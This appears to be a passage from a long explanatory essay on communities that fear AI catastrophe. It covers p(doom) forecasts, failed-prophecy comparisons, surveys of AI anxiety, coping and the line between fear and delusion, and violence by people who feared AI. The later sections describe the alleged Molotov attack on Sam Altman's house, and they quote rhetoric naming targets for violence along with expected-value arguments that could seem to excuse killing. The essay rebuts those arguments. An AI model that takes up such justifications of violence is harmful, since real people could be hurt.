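| Lifland, August 2026 | Under 50% | AI kills all humans | None stated | The AI is misaligned |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None stated |
| Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, November 2026 | Perhaps 20% | Death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war | Within a year | None stated |

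Shlegeris and Hubinger quite possibly disagree about very little, although Shlegeris would seem twenty times as alarmed if Hubinger's 10% chance over a decade were spread evenly, at about 1% a year. Hubinger gave the 10% only as a minimum and didn't say how the risk is spread over the ten years. Shlegeris included wars that most people might survive, and was writing after the METR report.

One person can also honestly give different figures for p(doom), depending on what is being asked. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that AI permanently takes over, and a 40% chance that it kills everyone if it does. Her p(doom) is 12% if the term means only extinction, and 30% if it covers existential risk in general. If she also expects governments to step in, she has a third figure for the case where they don't. Some published forecasts are conditional in this way. AI 2027, for example, gives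 dates that assume companies go as fast as they technically can.

Giving numbers can also signal membership. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one member said their median for superintelligence was closer to Lifland's and their median for superhuman coding closer to Kokotajlo's. After a closer look, they posted a correction saying this was wrong and adding that their views "aren't that stable on reflection". Few outsiders could follow the exchange, but it shows insiders that the writer knows the milestones, has a position on each of them and is willing to correct themselves in public.

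A calm tone signals membership in the group and earns respect there, but it can make outsiders doubt that the speaker means it. Wennerberg thought that Hubinger had announced a chance of human extinction like a "fun little factoid", and that Shlegeris had buried a terrifying claim in qualifiers. Wennerberg presumes that both are sincere and that their community values keeping a cool head, but most people expect someone who foresees the end of the world to sound frightened.

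If giving certain estimates signals membership in the community, members may drift toward each other's estimates. In 2021 Lifland discounted early dates because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased toward them. In mid-2024, however, he moved his median from 2038 to 2035, and he thinks this was partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines." He says he has forgotten the exact reason. Those people may have had good arguments, or he may have absorbed the local consensus.

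A forum member quoted in *Broad Timelines* tries to limit this by publishing probabilities that give less weight to other people's opinions, to avoid "deference cascades". If everyone adjusts toward everyone else's estimates before publishing their own, one person's hunch can look like agreement among ten experts. There doesn't seem to be any study of whether members trust people with low probabilities less, which would be the clearest sign that the badge matters.

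### When the date passes

Critics of people who predict disaster often cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers by flying saucer. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group and pretended to believe. Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early that morning Martin said she had received a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, the believers then became more convinced and started seeking converts, which they had hardly done before. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they believe conflicts with what they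 know or do. Winning converts would relieve the discomfort by making the belief seem true.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, went through Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that the book's central claims were false and that the psychologists knew it. Martin's followers had been seeking converts for months before the prophecy failed. They had written to editors, announced a book and pressed visiting teenagers to believe they were among the chosen. After the prophecy failed, the group dissolved. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and neither she nor her followers defended the prophecy in 24 volumes of her later teachings.

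The researchers had also influenced what they were studying. The group regarded Riecken as a spiritual figure, "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, her most important follower, went after him and gave the speech about not being able to afford doubt, which Riecken took as support for the theory. Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message saying the flood had been called off only after that.

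Kelly adds that researchers who studied other failed predictions, including those of the Jehovah's Witnesses, mostly found that the groups recruited less afterwards. Groups that survived are also easier to find, because groups that collapsed leave little to study. Two of the five groups that one influential review counted as survivors had collapsed immediately.

Some scholars think Kelly goes too far. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after the prophecy failed. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, co-written by the psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones, argues that the theory never implied that believers always double down, and that thousands of later experiments support it. Both objections leave Kelly's account of the 1954 group largely intact, so the group is no longer a safe example of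 believers growing more certain after a failure. This matters to the AI communities because, as a member pointed out in a LessWrong discussion of Kelly's paper, Yudkowsky had used the book as a source for an essay on how groups become more extreme when their doubters leave.

AI forecasts resemble failed prophecies in that the fear remains when the predicted date moves. Most of the people Obsolete interviewed after the disappointing release of GPT-5 gave slightly later dates than they had a year before, but were as committed as ever. "Thank God we have more time," said Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher. This is consistent if they never thought the danger depended on a particular year, but it also means that no missed year could change their minds.

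The differences are larger. The AI 2027 team stated probabilities, graded themselves in public before the date arrived and explained why they had changed their minds. Their forecasts also came closer, whereas a prophet who always needs a little more time would keep the end at a fixed distance. Kokotajlo's median was about 52 years away in 2018 and about five years away in January 2026, and the team's dates have come closer since then.

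Predictions of extinction are very hard to check. If one came true, nobody would be left to confirm it, and survival is only weak evidence against them. Suppose someone is undecided between a pessimist, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%, and a sceptic, who puts it at 0.1%. If humanity survives the decade, that person should lower their trust in the pessimist from 50% to only about 47%, because the pessimist also thought survival likely. The earlier steps of a scenario are much easier to test, so the team's predictions about coding and research speed deserve more attention than the scenario's ending.

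The first big test comes at the end of 2027. If there is no superhuman AI researcher by then and companies have kept going at full speed, the November forecast will have missed. If companies slow down, the forecast will not apply, and campaigners may say that their warnings worked. Martin's last message made a similar claim about the flood, but outsiders can check whether a company stopped training its models.

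## Anxiety, grief and coping

People who take a forecast like *AI 2027* seriously may have to live for years without knowing whether it is right. Some rarely think about it day to day, while others can think of little else.

Worry is a run of thoughts about what might go wrong. Anxiety is a broader state that also includes tension, poor sleep and constant watchfulness. Dread is fear of one particular prospect. Anticipatory grief is mourning for a loss that hasn't happened yet. The psychiatrist Erich Lindemann described it in 1944 in the families of soldiers who might not come home. One wife seemed to have grieved so thoroughly that when her husband returned alive, she no longer loved him and wanted a divorce. Similarly, someone who mourns the children or long career they expected to have may give these up because of a catastrophe that never happens.

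Worrying about a real danger is not a disorder. American psychiatrists diagnose generalised anxiety disorder when someone worries excessively on most days for at least six months, can't easily control it, and has symptoms such as muscle tension or poor sleep that cause serious distress or interfere with ordinary life. "Excessively" means out of proportion to how likely or how bad the feared event is. A therapist can easily judge this when someone is afraid of lifts, but it is much harder with AI, because experts' estimates of the danger differ enormously and the therapist can't resolve the disagreement.

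The other criteria are more useful here. A researcher who puts the risk at 30% but sleeps, works and sees friends probably doesn't have a disorder, while someone who puts it at 1% and hasn't slept properly for months may well have one. A person can also be right about the danger and still have a disorder, just as people with cancer can develop one over their illness.

### What the surveys measure

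In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a similar majority in a Politico poll from September 2026. But both polls measured belief, and "terrified" is the headline's word. People can believe extinction is likely without thinking about it much.

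Chapman University's yearly survey asks Americans how afraid they are. In the 2026 edition, conducted in the spring, fears about AI reached the top ten for the first time, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). AI "harming the political process" ranked third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, notes that fear of AI outranked fear of a loved one dying or becoming seriously ill.

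People answering the survey probably rate how bad they think a public problem is, so the results shouldn't be read as a ranking of distress. Corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year, but few people lie awake over them the way they would over a sick child. Marketplace also reports that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. That probably isn't true in the AI catastrophe communities, where many of the most worried people use AI daily or build it.

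The AI fears that ranked high in the survey concern politics, the economy, the environment, work and relationships, which are all different from extinction. Other polls measure still other things:

- Gallup found that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year, according to Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*.
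- Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 64% of Americans think AI will undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. The other 36% chose the opposite statement, that AI will free people to find more purpose.
- Job replacement is the main fear in the survey covered by TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*, though it ranks well below harm to politics in Chapman's.

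The term "AI anxiety" often covers several different fears, and a person could hold all of them and still think extinction absurd. KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) reports a claim by Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy, that one in four Americans is anxious about AI. Thriveworks includes job security, privacy, climate change and "overall existential dread" under the term, so its figure is almost useless for estimating how many people fear a catastrophe. The company also benefits if more people think they need treatment for AI anxiety.

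Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang developed the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, a validated questionnaire, in Taiwan. Its 21 items cover learning to use AI, losing work to it, its misuse or malfunction, and unease about humanlike machines. One item mentions AI getting out of control, but a high total could come entirely from worry about work and new software. There doesn't seem to be a well-tested scale for distress about AI catastrophe.

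Research on climate anxiety is further along and offers a model. In 2020 the psychologists Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia published a 13-item scale to measure how much thinking about climate change disturbs people's sleep, concentration, work or social life. In 2021 Caroline Hickman, a psychotherapist, and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. How worried people are and whether their feelings harm their daily lives are also the right questions to ask about AI, though the proportions may differ.

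### What therapists hear

*AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) summarises a New York Times report of 1 October 2026, published about three weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told the newspaper that talking about fears of AI had become a regular part of her workday. She said she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career, and clients outside the technology industry raised these fears too. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, uses the term "techistential dread" for the dizzying uncertainty about whether a new technology will help or hurt people, which is broader than a fear of extinction.

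These accounts show that some people are distressed enough to raise the subject in therapy. We can't tell from them how common this is, because Silicon Valley has an unusual number of people who work on AI. Coleman's prediction that the number of people raising it will probably rise "exponentially" is a guess.

Clients' fears about AI can also be about their own worth. Elaine Ryan, a psychologist in Ireland, hears clients and readers ask where they fit now and what they can offer that AI can't, according to Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness*. She thinks AI activates old beliefs such as "I'm not good enough". A therapist can help someone examine a belief like that, but it is much less clear how a therapist should respond to the belief that everyone may die, which isn't about the client.

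Fear of losing a job to AI can lead to fear of being killed by it. In 2023 a content writer asked for help on the Effective Altruism Forum. After trying ChatGPT, she had worried about losing her job and decided to learn as much as she could about AI. She soon came across an interview with Hinton and then one with Yudkowsky, and started to worry that AI would kill her. She spent a month looking for an article saying that most experts didn't expect this, but found none that satisfied her. By the time she posted, she was spending every free moment looking up other people's estimates of p(doom), which she compared to getting diagnoses from "about 30 different doctors."

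Her friends and family thought the fear was ridiculous. She didn't think she could do anything about the danger, and she was struggling to save money, look for a job she liked or take care of her mental health. Her distress came at least as much from not knowing whom to believe as from believing the worst, so a new estimate was unlikely to help. One person who replied encouraged her to keep writing about what she was learning, because clear explanations were valuable. Others argued about whether supervolcanoes could plausibly cause extinction, which was a reasonable debate but didn't address her question about how to cope.

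### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post on LessWrong announcing that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of controlling AI, so people should help humanity die with a little more dignity. Because the post appeared on April Fools' Day, readers were unsure how much of it was a joke.

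He proposed measuring dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, where the odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Each doubling of the odds earns one bit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% earns about one bit, as does raising it from 0.001% to 0.002%, while going from 50% to 51% earns only about 0.06 bits. Somebody who has almost no hope can still make progress on this scale. In expected lives saved, though, going from 0.001% to 0.002% counts for a thousandth as much as going from 1% to 2%. The scale is useful for keeping up morale, but it would be a poor guide to which projects to fund if some of them had a much better chance.

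The post also argued against a more cheerful way of coping, which is to assume that something convenient is true because one's work would be hopeless otherwise. Someone who makes three such assumptions, each with a 1-in-5 chance of being true, is preparing for a world with a 1-in-125 chance of existing.

Many readers hated Yudkowsky's framing of "dying with dignity". In a popular reply, a user called AI_WAIFU rejected it with an obscenity and insisted on trying to win whatever the odds. Jeffrey Ladish answered with a post called "Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs". In card games, an out is a card that could still win a losing hand, and a good player acts as if it will come. Ladish and Yudkowsky both recommend looking for whatever raises the chance of survival and working on it, but they disagree about what people can bear to tell themselves as they do. Nobody seems to have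 tested which version leaves readers less distressed or more likely to keep working.

Yudkowsky (2025) returned to the subject more than three years later in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*. When journalists ask how he copes, he says that he has "a great distaste for drama" and remembers that "it's not about me". As a fiction writer, he considers going mad as the world ends a cliché that he wouldn't write for an intelligent character and won't act out himself. He doubts that his methods will work for anyone else, which is a sensible warning because he says he started practising this habit at about nine.

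Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gave more ordinary advice in a 2023 post for worried readers. He advised them to keep living in a way that would still make sense if the catastrophe never came, including saving for retirement and having children if they wanted them. This is reasonable even for quite pessimistic people, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% still has, by their own estimate, an even chance of needing retirement savings.

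### Ways of coping

One way to feel less anxious about warnings of AI catastrophe is to be persuaded that they are wrong. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) offer a reading list for people made anxious by the warnings. They argue that people who predict doom and AI enthusiasts share a mistaken belief that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable. If they are right, the list can relieve the fear by correcting the belief that causes it. But a comforting book can be wrong, and the comfort may last only until the next alarming headline.

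People can read less about AI catastrophe without settling the argument over how likely it is. The best evidence that this helps comes from research on other disasters. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, the psychologist Alison Holman and colleagues surveyed 4,675 Americans. People who had followed six or more hours of coverage a day in the following week reported more acute stress than people who had been at or near the bombing. Distressed people may also watch more news, so the coverage may not have caused all of the difference. Still, a person who checks p(doom) estimates every evening loses very little by checking once a month, because the estimates rarely change what they should do the next day.

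Ryan seems to advise the opposite. She tells people who are anxious about AI to watch for avoidance and approach the technology gradually. Both can be right because they suit different people. Someone who won't open a chatbot because it makes them feel worthless may benefit from using one. But someone who compulsively reads about extinction is already very familiar with the subject and probably needs to leave some questions unanswered.

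Acceptance means letting a frightening thought be there without arguing with it or obeying it. *Raised By a Doomer* (2026), a reader's essay in Tangle about taking danger seriously, opens with something similar. The writer puts away a phone, breathes through a familiar tightness in the throat, and looks at the trees and the children playing. Acceptance and commitment therapy teaches this skill along with acting on one's values, and trials suggest that it reduces anxiety in general. Accepting a fear is easily confused with accepting the feared outcome, but a person who has stopped fighting the feeling can still work to prevent the outcome.

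Humour is common in these communities, from the spinning wheel at protests to the date on Yudkowsky's post. Tangle's *What to do when you think the world is ending* (2026), another reader's essay, promises "a good time in the face of death and societal collapse". Whether the jokes help may depend on the kind of joke. In 2003 the psychologist Rod Martin and colleagues found that people who use humour to cheer themselves up tend to be less anxious, while people who put themselves down to amuse others tend to be more anxious. These are correlations from everyday life, and calm people may just find it easier to joke.

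Company helps with the problem the content writer had at home, where nobody took her seriously. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic where people from AI start-ups, large technology companies, research non-profits and activist groups shared their fears over chips and cookies. There seems to be no research on whether gatherings like this reduce distress, but research on friendship suggests a possible drawback. The psychologist Amanda Rose and colleagues followed 813 American schoolchildren for six months and found that friends who repeatedly went over their problems together grew closer, but the girls also became more anxious and depressed. Adults at a picnic are very different from schoolchildren, but a group that meets only to talk about extinction might benefit from talking about other things too.

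Therapy has the strongest evidence of any of these methods, though none of that evidence comes from people who fear AI catastrophe. Randomised trials show that generalised anxiety is reduced by cognitive behavioural therapy, which changes the habits of thought and behaviour that keep a problem going. A therapist could treat the content writer's constant checking and her neglect of her own plans without taking a view on p(doom).

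Finding a therapist who will do that may be hard. *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers* (Ramaiz, 2026) is a clinician's appeal to LessWrong readers. Ramaiz thinks people who work in AI spend their first few sessions explaining their jobs, often to someone who knows little about how fast the technology is developing. Ramaiz proposes two free online classes for therapists and a public directory of those who complete them. Knowing the subject would save time and might stop a therapist from treating the belief itself as the symptom. But a therapist who shares the client's fear could find it harder to notice when it has become a disorder.

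### Does activism relieve dread or keep it alive?

Wiblin offers action as an answer to powerlessness. He argues that people who can work on AI risk full time should do so, and that everyone else can make politicians more afraid of being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about. His argument is about reducing the danger, and there seems to be no study of whether taking action also makes volunteers in the AI movement feel better.

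The most relevant climate study is a 2022 survey of 284 young adults in the United States by the psychologist Sarah Schwartz and colleagues. Those whose anxiety about climate change interfered with their thinking and emotions tended to have more symptoms of depression. This link was weaker among people who took part in collective action, such as campaigning with a group, but not among those who took individual action, such as recycling. The survey took place at a single time, so the reason may be that less depressed people have more energy to go to meetings.

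In another climate study, published in 2012, the psychologist Maria Ojala reported on 293 Swedish twelve-year-olds. The children who coped by thinking about what they could do about climate change had more negative feelings in general. Those who found reasons for hope, for example by trusting that other people were working on the problem too, had fewer, and were just as willing to act. A child who feels personally responsible for the climate has taken on a job nobody can finish, as has a volunteer who feels personally responsible for preventing extinction.

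Activists also have to keep thinking about what frightens them, because they follow the news, repeat the warning to strangers and spend time with others who do the same. Rehman, the student who put her degree on hold for PauseAI, still cries about AI several times a week. She might cry more if she didn't volunteer, so this doesn't show that volunteering makes her feel worse.

*Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) raises a version of this worry from inside LessWrong. A friend of Valentine's compares talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but is repeating. Each year the crisis feels closer and more urgent, yet the community may only be repeating the same cycle. Valentine proposes that members seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in mid-2025. Agreeing on such a condition in advance is a good idea, before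 anyone knows whether it will be convenient. By late 2026 the condition looked unlikely to be met, because AI had become far more capable and forecasters were predicting earlier dates. Such a cycle would produce a rising sense of alarm, but so would a real and growing danger.

PauseAI, which gets about 200 volunteer applications a month, could run a much better test. It could randomly assign two months of applicants to start immediately or wait eight weeks, then ask all of them about their sleep, mood and worry. Each group would have about 200 people, enough to detect a fairly small difference. Until then, the best guess is that activism relieves helplessness more reliably than it relieves fear. Activism probably works best for people who have a definite task, colleagues and time off. Some people would choose to campaign even if it made them feel worse, as firefighters accept danger, and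 that needn't be a mistake.

### When the end of the world is a delusion

Very rarely, a belief that the world is ending is a symptom of psychosis. Jack and Panchal (2021), in *Soaring seas, forest fires and deadly drought*, cite a standard definition of a delusion as a false belief that doesn't fit the person's background and that they can't be talked out of. An overvalued idea is an understandable idea that someone pursues further than is reasonable, and it may be based on true evidence. Large groups can also share beliefs that sound strange to outsiders. Jack and Panchal, who write mainly about climate conspiracy theories, advise clinicians to look for other symptoms or trouble functioning before diagnosing anyone who holds such a belief.

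A literature search found only one published case of a delusion about climate apocalypse. A 17-year-old boy with depression became convinced that if he drank water, millions of people would die because supplies would run out. He also had "visions" of an apocalypse. Water shortages are real, and a scientist might fear them more than he did, but his belief was a delusion because his own drinking could not cause millions of deaths.

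Gedevani, Kopeiko and colleagues (2022), in *Religious End-World delusion*, examined 60 patients in Moscow with religious delusions. Fifty-one had acute delusions and sensed that the end was coming and that they were part of it. Antipsychotic drugs quickly reduced symptoms in 31 of these patients. The other nine patients had built a systematic theory and found "confirmations" of it in everyday life. The researchers warn that such patients are at high risk of acting on their delusions. This warning applies to people with severe mental illness and does not cover people who read forecasts.

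An AI safety researcher who expects a catastrophe usually differs from these patients. Other people can read the arguments that persuaded her and try to refute them. She typically holds the belief as a probability and may change it when new evidence arrives, and she doesn't think the catastrophe depends on what she drinks. She may still be wrong, since groups of sane people have often shared false beliefs for what seemed like good reasons. The category of overvalued ideas is harder to apply to her, because if she gives up everything else in her life for AI safety, whether that is "beyond the bounds of reason" depends partly on how large the danger is.

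Calling such a researcher deluded avoids answering her arguments, and it might put her off seeking help for ordinary anxiety. The opposite mistake, taking a delusion for ordinary concern about AI, is easier to make inside an AI catastrophe community. Jack and Panchal note that delusions reflect the fears of their time. Americans' delusions involved syphilis in the early twentieth century, Nazis during the Second World War and communists during the Cold War, so some will presumably involve AI. Where everyone talks about the end of the world, friends may not notice that one of them has stopped sleeping, thinks an AI is sending him secret messages, and is certain that only he can stop the catastrophe. He needs a doctor quickly, however likely an AI catastrophe is.

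## Violence by people who feared AI

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It set fire to a gate but injured nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. His is the clearest known case of alleged violence by someone who feared that AI would cause human extinction. Fear of AI explains less in the other cases that people often mention alongside this one.

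### The attack on Sam Altman's house

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California says Moreno-Gama travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). Prosecutors say that after attacking the house, he tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, which legally can include some incendiary devices. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house (Hayek, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder for Molotov Attack*, 2026). Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty in the state case.

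Police say he was carrying a document headed "Your Last Warning". According to prosecutors, in it he admitted trying to kill Altman, called for the killing of other AI executives and investors, and asked readers to join him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also wrote of humanity's "impending extinction". The document ended with a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as "a sign from the divine".

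Moreno-Gama had also posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after a crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The message looks ominous now, but a peaceful campaigner could have written it too. PauseAI told Fortune that he was never a member and that none of his messages explicitly called for violence. Stop AI said he also joined its public forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after someone firmly told him it would.

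The U.S. Attorney said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, blames a mental health crisis and says he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). Both explanations could be partly right, because a person can learn about extinction risk from a public argument and then, while ill, conclude that he has to kill someone.

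Forensic psychiatrists often have to distinguish mental illness from strongly held belief. Rahman (2018), in *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs*, argues that most terrorists act on rigid beliefs they share with a group, not on delusions. The first psychiatrists to examine Anders Breivik, who committed a mass murder in Norway, thought he had delusions, but the court decided that he shared his beliefs with other right-wing extremists and held him responsible. Many people share Moreno-Gama's reported belief that AI may cause extinction, but very few of them think anyone should be killed over it. Rahman's account does little to predict who will become violent, since nobody knows how many people hold such beliefs and never hurt anyone.

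At a hearing on 8 July, Ward said that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his diagnosis could make him eligible for diversion (treatment in place of prosecution), but that the defence was not pursuing it for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing, which tests whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August. There don't seem to be any reports of its outcome or of a conviction. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that in June police were also looking for a woman who might have helped him.

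Within 48 hours of the firebombing, police arrested two other people for shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. Transformer says they reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama. Their motive is unknown, so the shooting shouldn't count as a second attack by someone who feared extinction.

### The Stop AI co-founder

Sam Kirchner founded Stop AI with Guido Reichstadter in 2024. Both had been involved in PauseAI, but Holly Elmore of PauseAI US says she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law in their protests. They later blockaded OpenAI's entrance.

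In November 2025, Kirchner assaulted a Stop AI member who had refused to give him access to the group's money, according to a Stop AI statement quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. He also renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him, told the police it was worried about AI developers' safety, and later alerted the companies. On 21 November, members found his home unlocked and no sign of him. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place after callers told police that he had threatened to "murder people" at its offices. He missed a court hearing that day, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. He was still missing in April 2026, and there is no report that he attacked anyone at an AI company.

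Fear of AI explains why Kirchner took up civil disobedience, but its role in the alleged assault is less clear. In a 2024 interview he said that a criminal record doesn't matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon", and the same reasoning could excuse worse crimes. But the alleged assault started with a dispute over money, his colleagues described his behaviour as erratic, and nobody knows what he intended when he left.

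Wynd Kaufmyn belonged to the same group and stood trial with him over the blockades. She went to jail in 2026 for locking OpenAI's doors during a protest, according to International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). Willingness to break the law and go to jail over AI is therefore a weak predictor of violence.

### The Zizians

The Zizians were a small group around a blogger known as Ziz, who had been part of the rationalist community in the San Francisco area. Authorities have linked the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. One associate of the group died when a landlord shot at tenants who were allegedly attacking him. The landlord was stabbed to death in January 2025. Three days later, another associate and a Border Patrol agent died in a shoot-out between associates of the group and agents in Vermont. The other two people killed were the parents of a third associate.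 Prosecutors have charged several people with crimes, including murder.

Nothing about the Zizian killings suggests an attempt to stop anyone from building AI, although Techdirt calls the group a doomer "murder cult", which makes fear of AI sound like the motive. None of the four victims worked on AI. The landlord had been trying to evict tenants over unpaid rent, and the agent died during a traffic stop. Fear of AI does help explain how the group met, because Ziz and some of the others had come to the area's rationalist scene through an interest in AI risk. Members also had radical views about the killing of animals and an unusual theory of the mind. The 2019 protest where police arrested four of them was against a rationalist organisation, not an AI company.

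### Threats with other motives

*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), reports that threats against AI companies rose in 2026. Five days after the attack on Altman's house, a man got into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. That same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children as "punishment" for a supposed theft.

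In late 2026, South Korean police raided the home of a man who had threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. He made the threat to the company's chatbot, Claude, apparently as a joke after its answers frustrated him, according to Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). None of these incidents seems to have been an attempt to prevent extinction, so a rising number of threats is weak evidence about the effects of extinction warnings.

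### Does talk of extinction cause violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who wrote the Techdirt article, argues that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even if nobody calls for violence. Émile Torres, the historian of extinction, made a more philosophical version of this argument in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* in 2023. Their combined argument is that extinction warnings make the stakes seem unlimited, that unlimited stakes seem to justify anything, and that some listeners will act on that belief.

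Torres's main evidence that people treat the stakes as unlimited is Nick Bostrom's 2013 argument that a tiny reduction in existential risk could be worth more than billions of lives. The Swedish scholar Olle Häggström illustrated the danger of this argument with a hypothetical case. The CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon, with a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who took Bostrom's argument literally might decide to kill everyone in Germany.

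That conclusion depends on counting people who haven't been born. A one-in-a-million chance of killing the eight billion people alive today amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, far fewer than Germany's 80 million or so inhabitants. But if the future could hold 10¹⁶ lives, the same chance amounts to ten billion expected lives lost. Many campaigners don't reason this way. Kirchner said Stop AI's motive was "preventing our loved ones, and all of humanity, from dying."

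The problem remains even if only living people count. Someone who thought that one killing would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point would still expect to save 80 million people. The weakest part of this reasoning is the belief that the killing would lower the risk at all. Several companies are building advanced AI, and each could replace a dead executive. An attack would also win sympathy for the victims and make peaceful campaigners look dangerous. When Kirchner disappeared, John Sherman, a podcast host who had interviewed him, publicly begged him not to use violence because it "would fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement."

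High stakes strengthen this reply. If even tiny changes in the risk matter more than almost anything else, a person who isn't sure that violence would help has a strong reason not to try it, because it might increase the risk. But this reason could disappear if the person became sure. Torres describes leaked notes from a 2022 workshop on AI safety at which someone suggested killing all AI researchers. It isn't clear whether this was a joke, but the notes include the objection that such proposals could be "harmful for AI governance". A moral rule against murder that holds whatever the consequences is safer, because it doesn't depend on predicting whether violence would help.

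Torres also criticises Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article for proposing a treaty that countries would enforce with military strikes, even at the risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky says he has never called for individual terrorism. People can consistently accept governments enforcing a treaty while rejecting one man's attack on a house, but Torres worries that some readers will miss the important difference between the two.

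Some listeners will almost certainly act violently, because almost any cause with millions of supporters will include a few violent people. The more important question is whether the warnings lead to more violence than there would otherwise have been, and that may depend on their wording. Someone who says that AI might kill everyone hasn't named an enemy, but others have. Kirchner said he wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people, and Reichstadter wrote in 2024 that if people treated AI developers in proportion to the danger, many would be shot. Sherman, who lost his job at the Center for AI Safety over a remark about burning down laboratories, named both a target and an act. If talk about extinction does cause violence, statements like these are the most likely cause, and campaigners could avoid them without lowering their estimate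 of the risk.

The AI industry's language may also contribute to violence. Experts quoted in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) think describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. If someone became violent after hearing from companies that nobody can stop AI and from campaigners that it will kill everyone, it would be very hard to tell which message drove him to it.

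### Condemnation, protest and the climate comparison

PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack on Altman's house. This is good evidence that neither group wanted the attack, but it doesn't rule out that their warnings influenced the attacker. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Fortune that people too easily confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force.

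Transformer's comparison with the climate movement counts against the idea that frightening warnings usually lead to attacks on executives, but the two cases differ. Climate change has many contributors and unfolds over decades, while some AI warnings are about a catastrophe within a few years and focus on a handful of companies with famous leaders. Radical environmentalists in the United States also set fire to buildings in the 1990s and 2000s, although they mostly attacked property rather than people.

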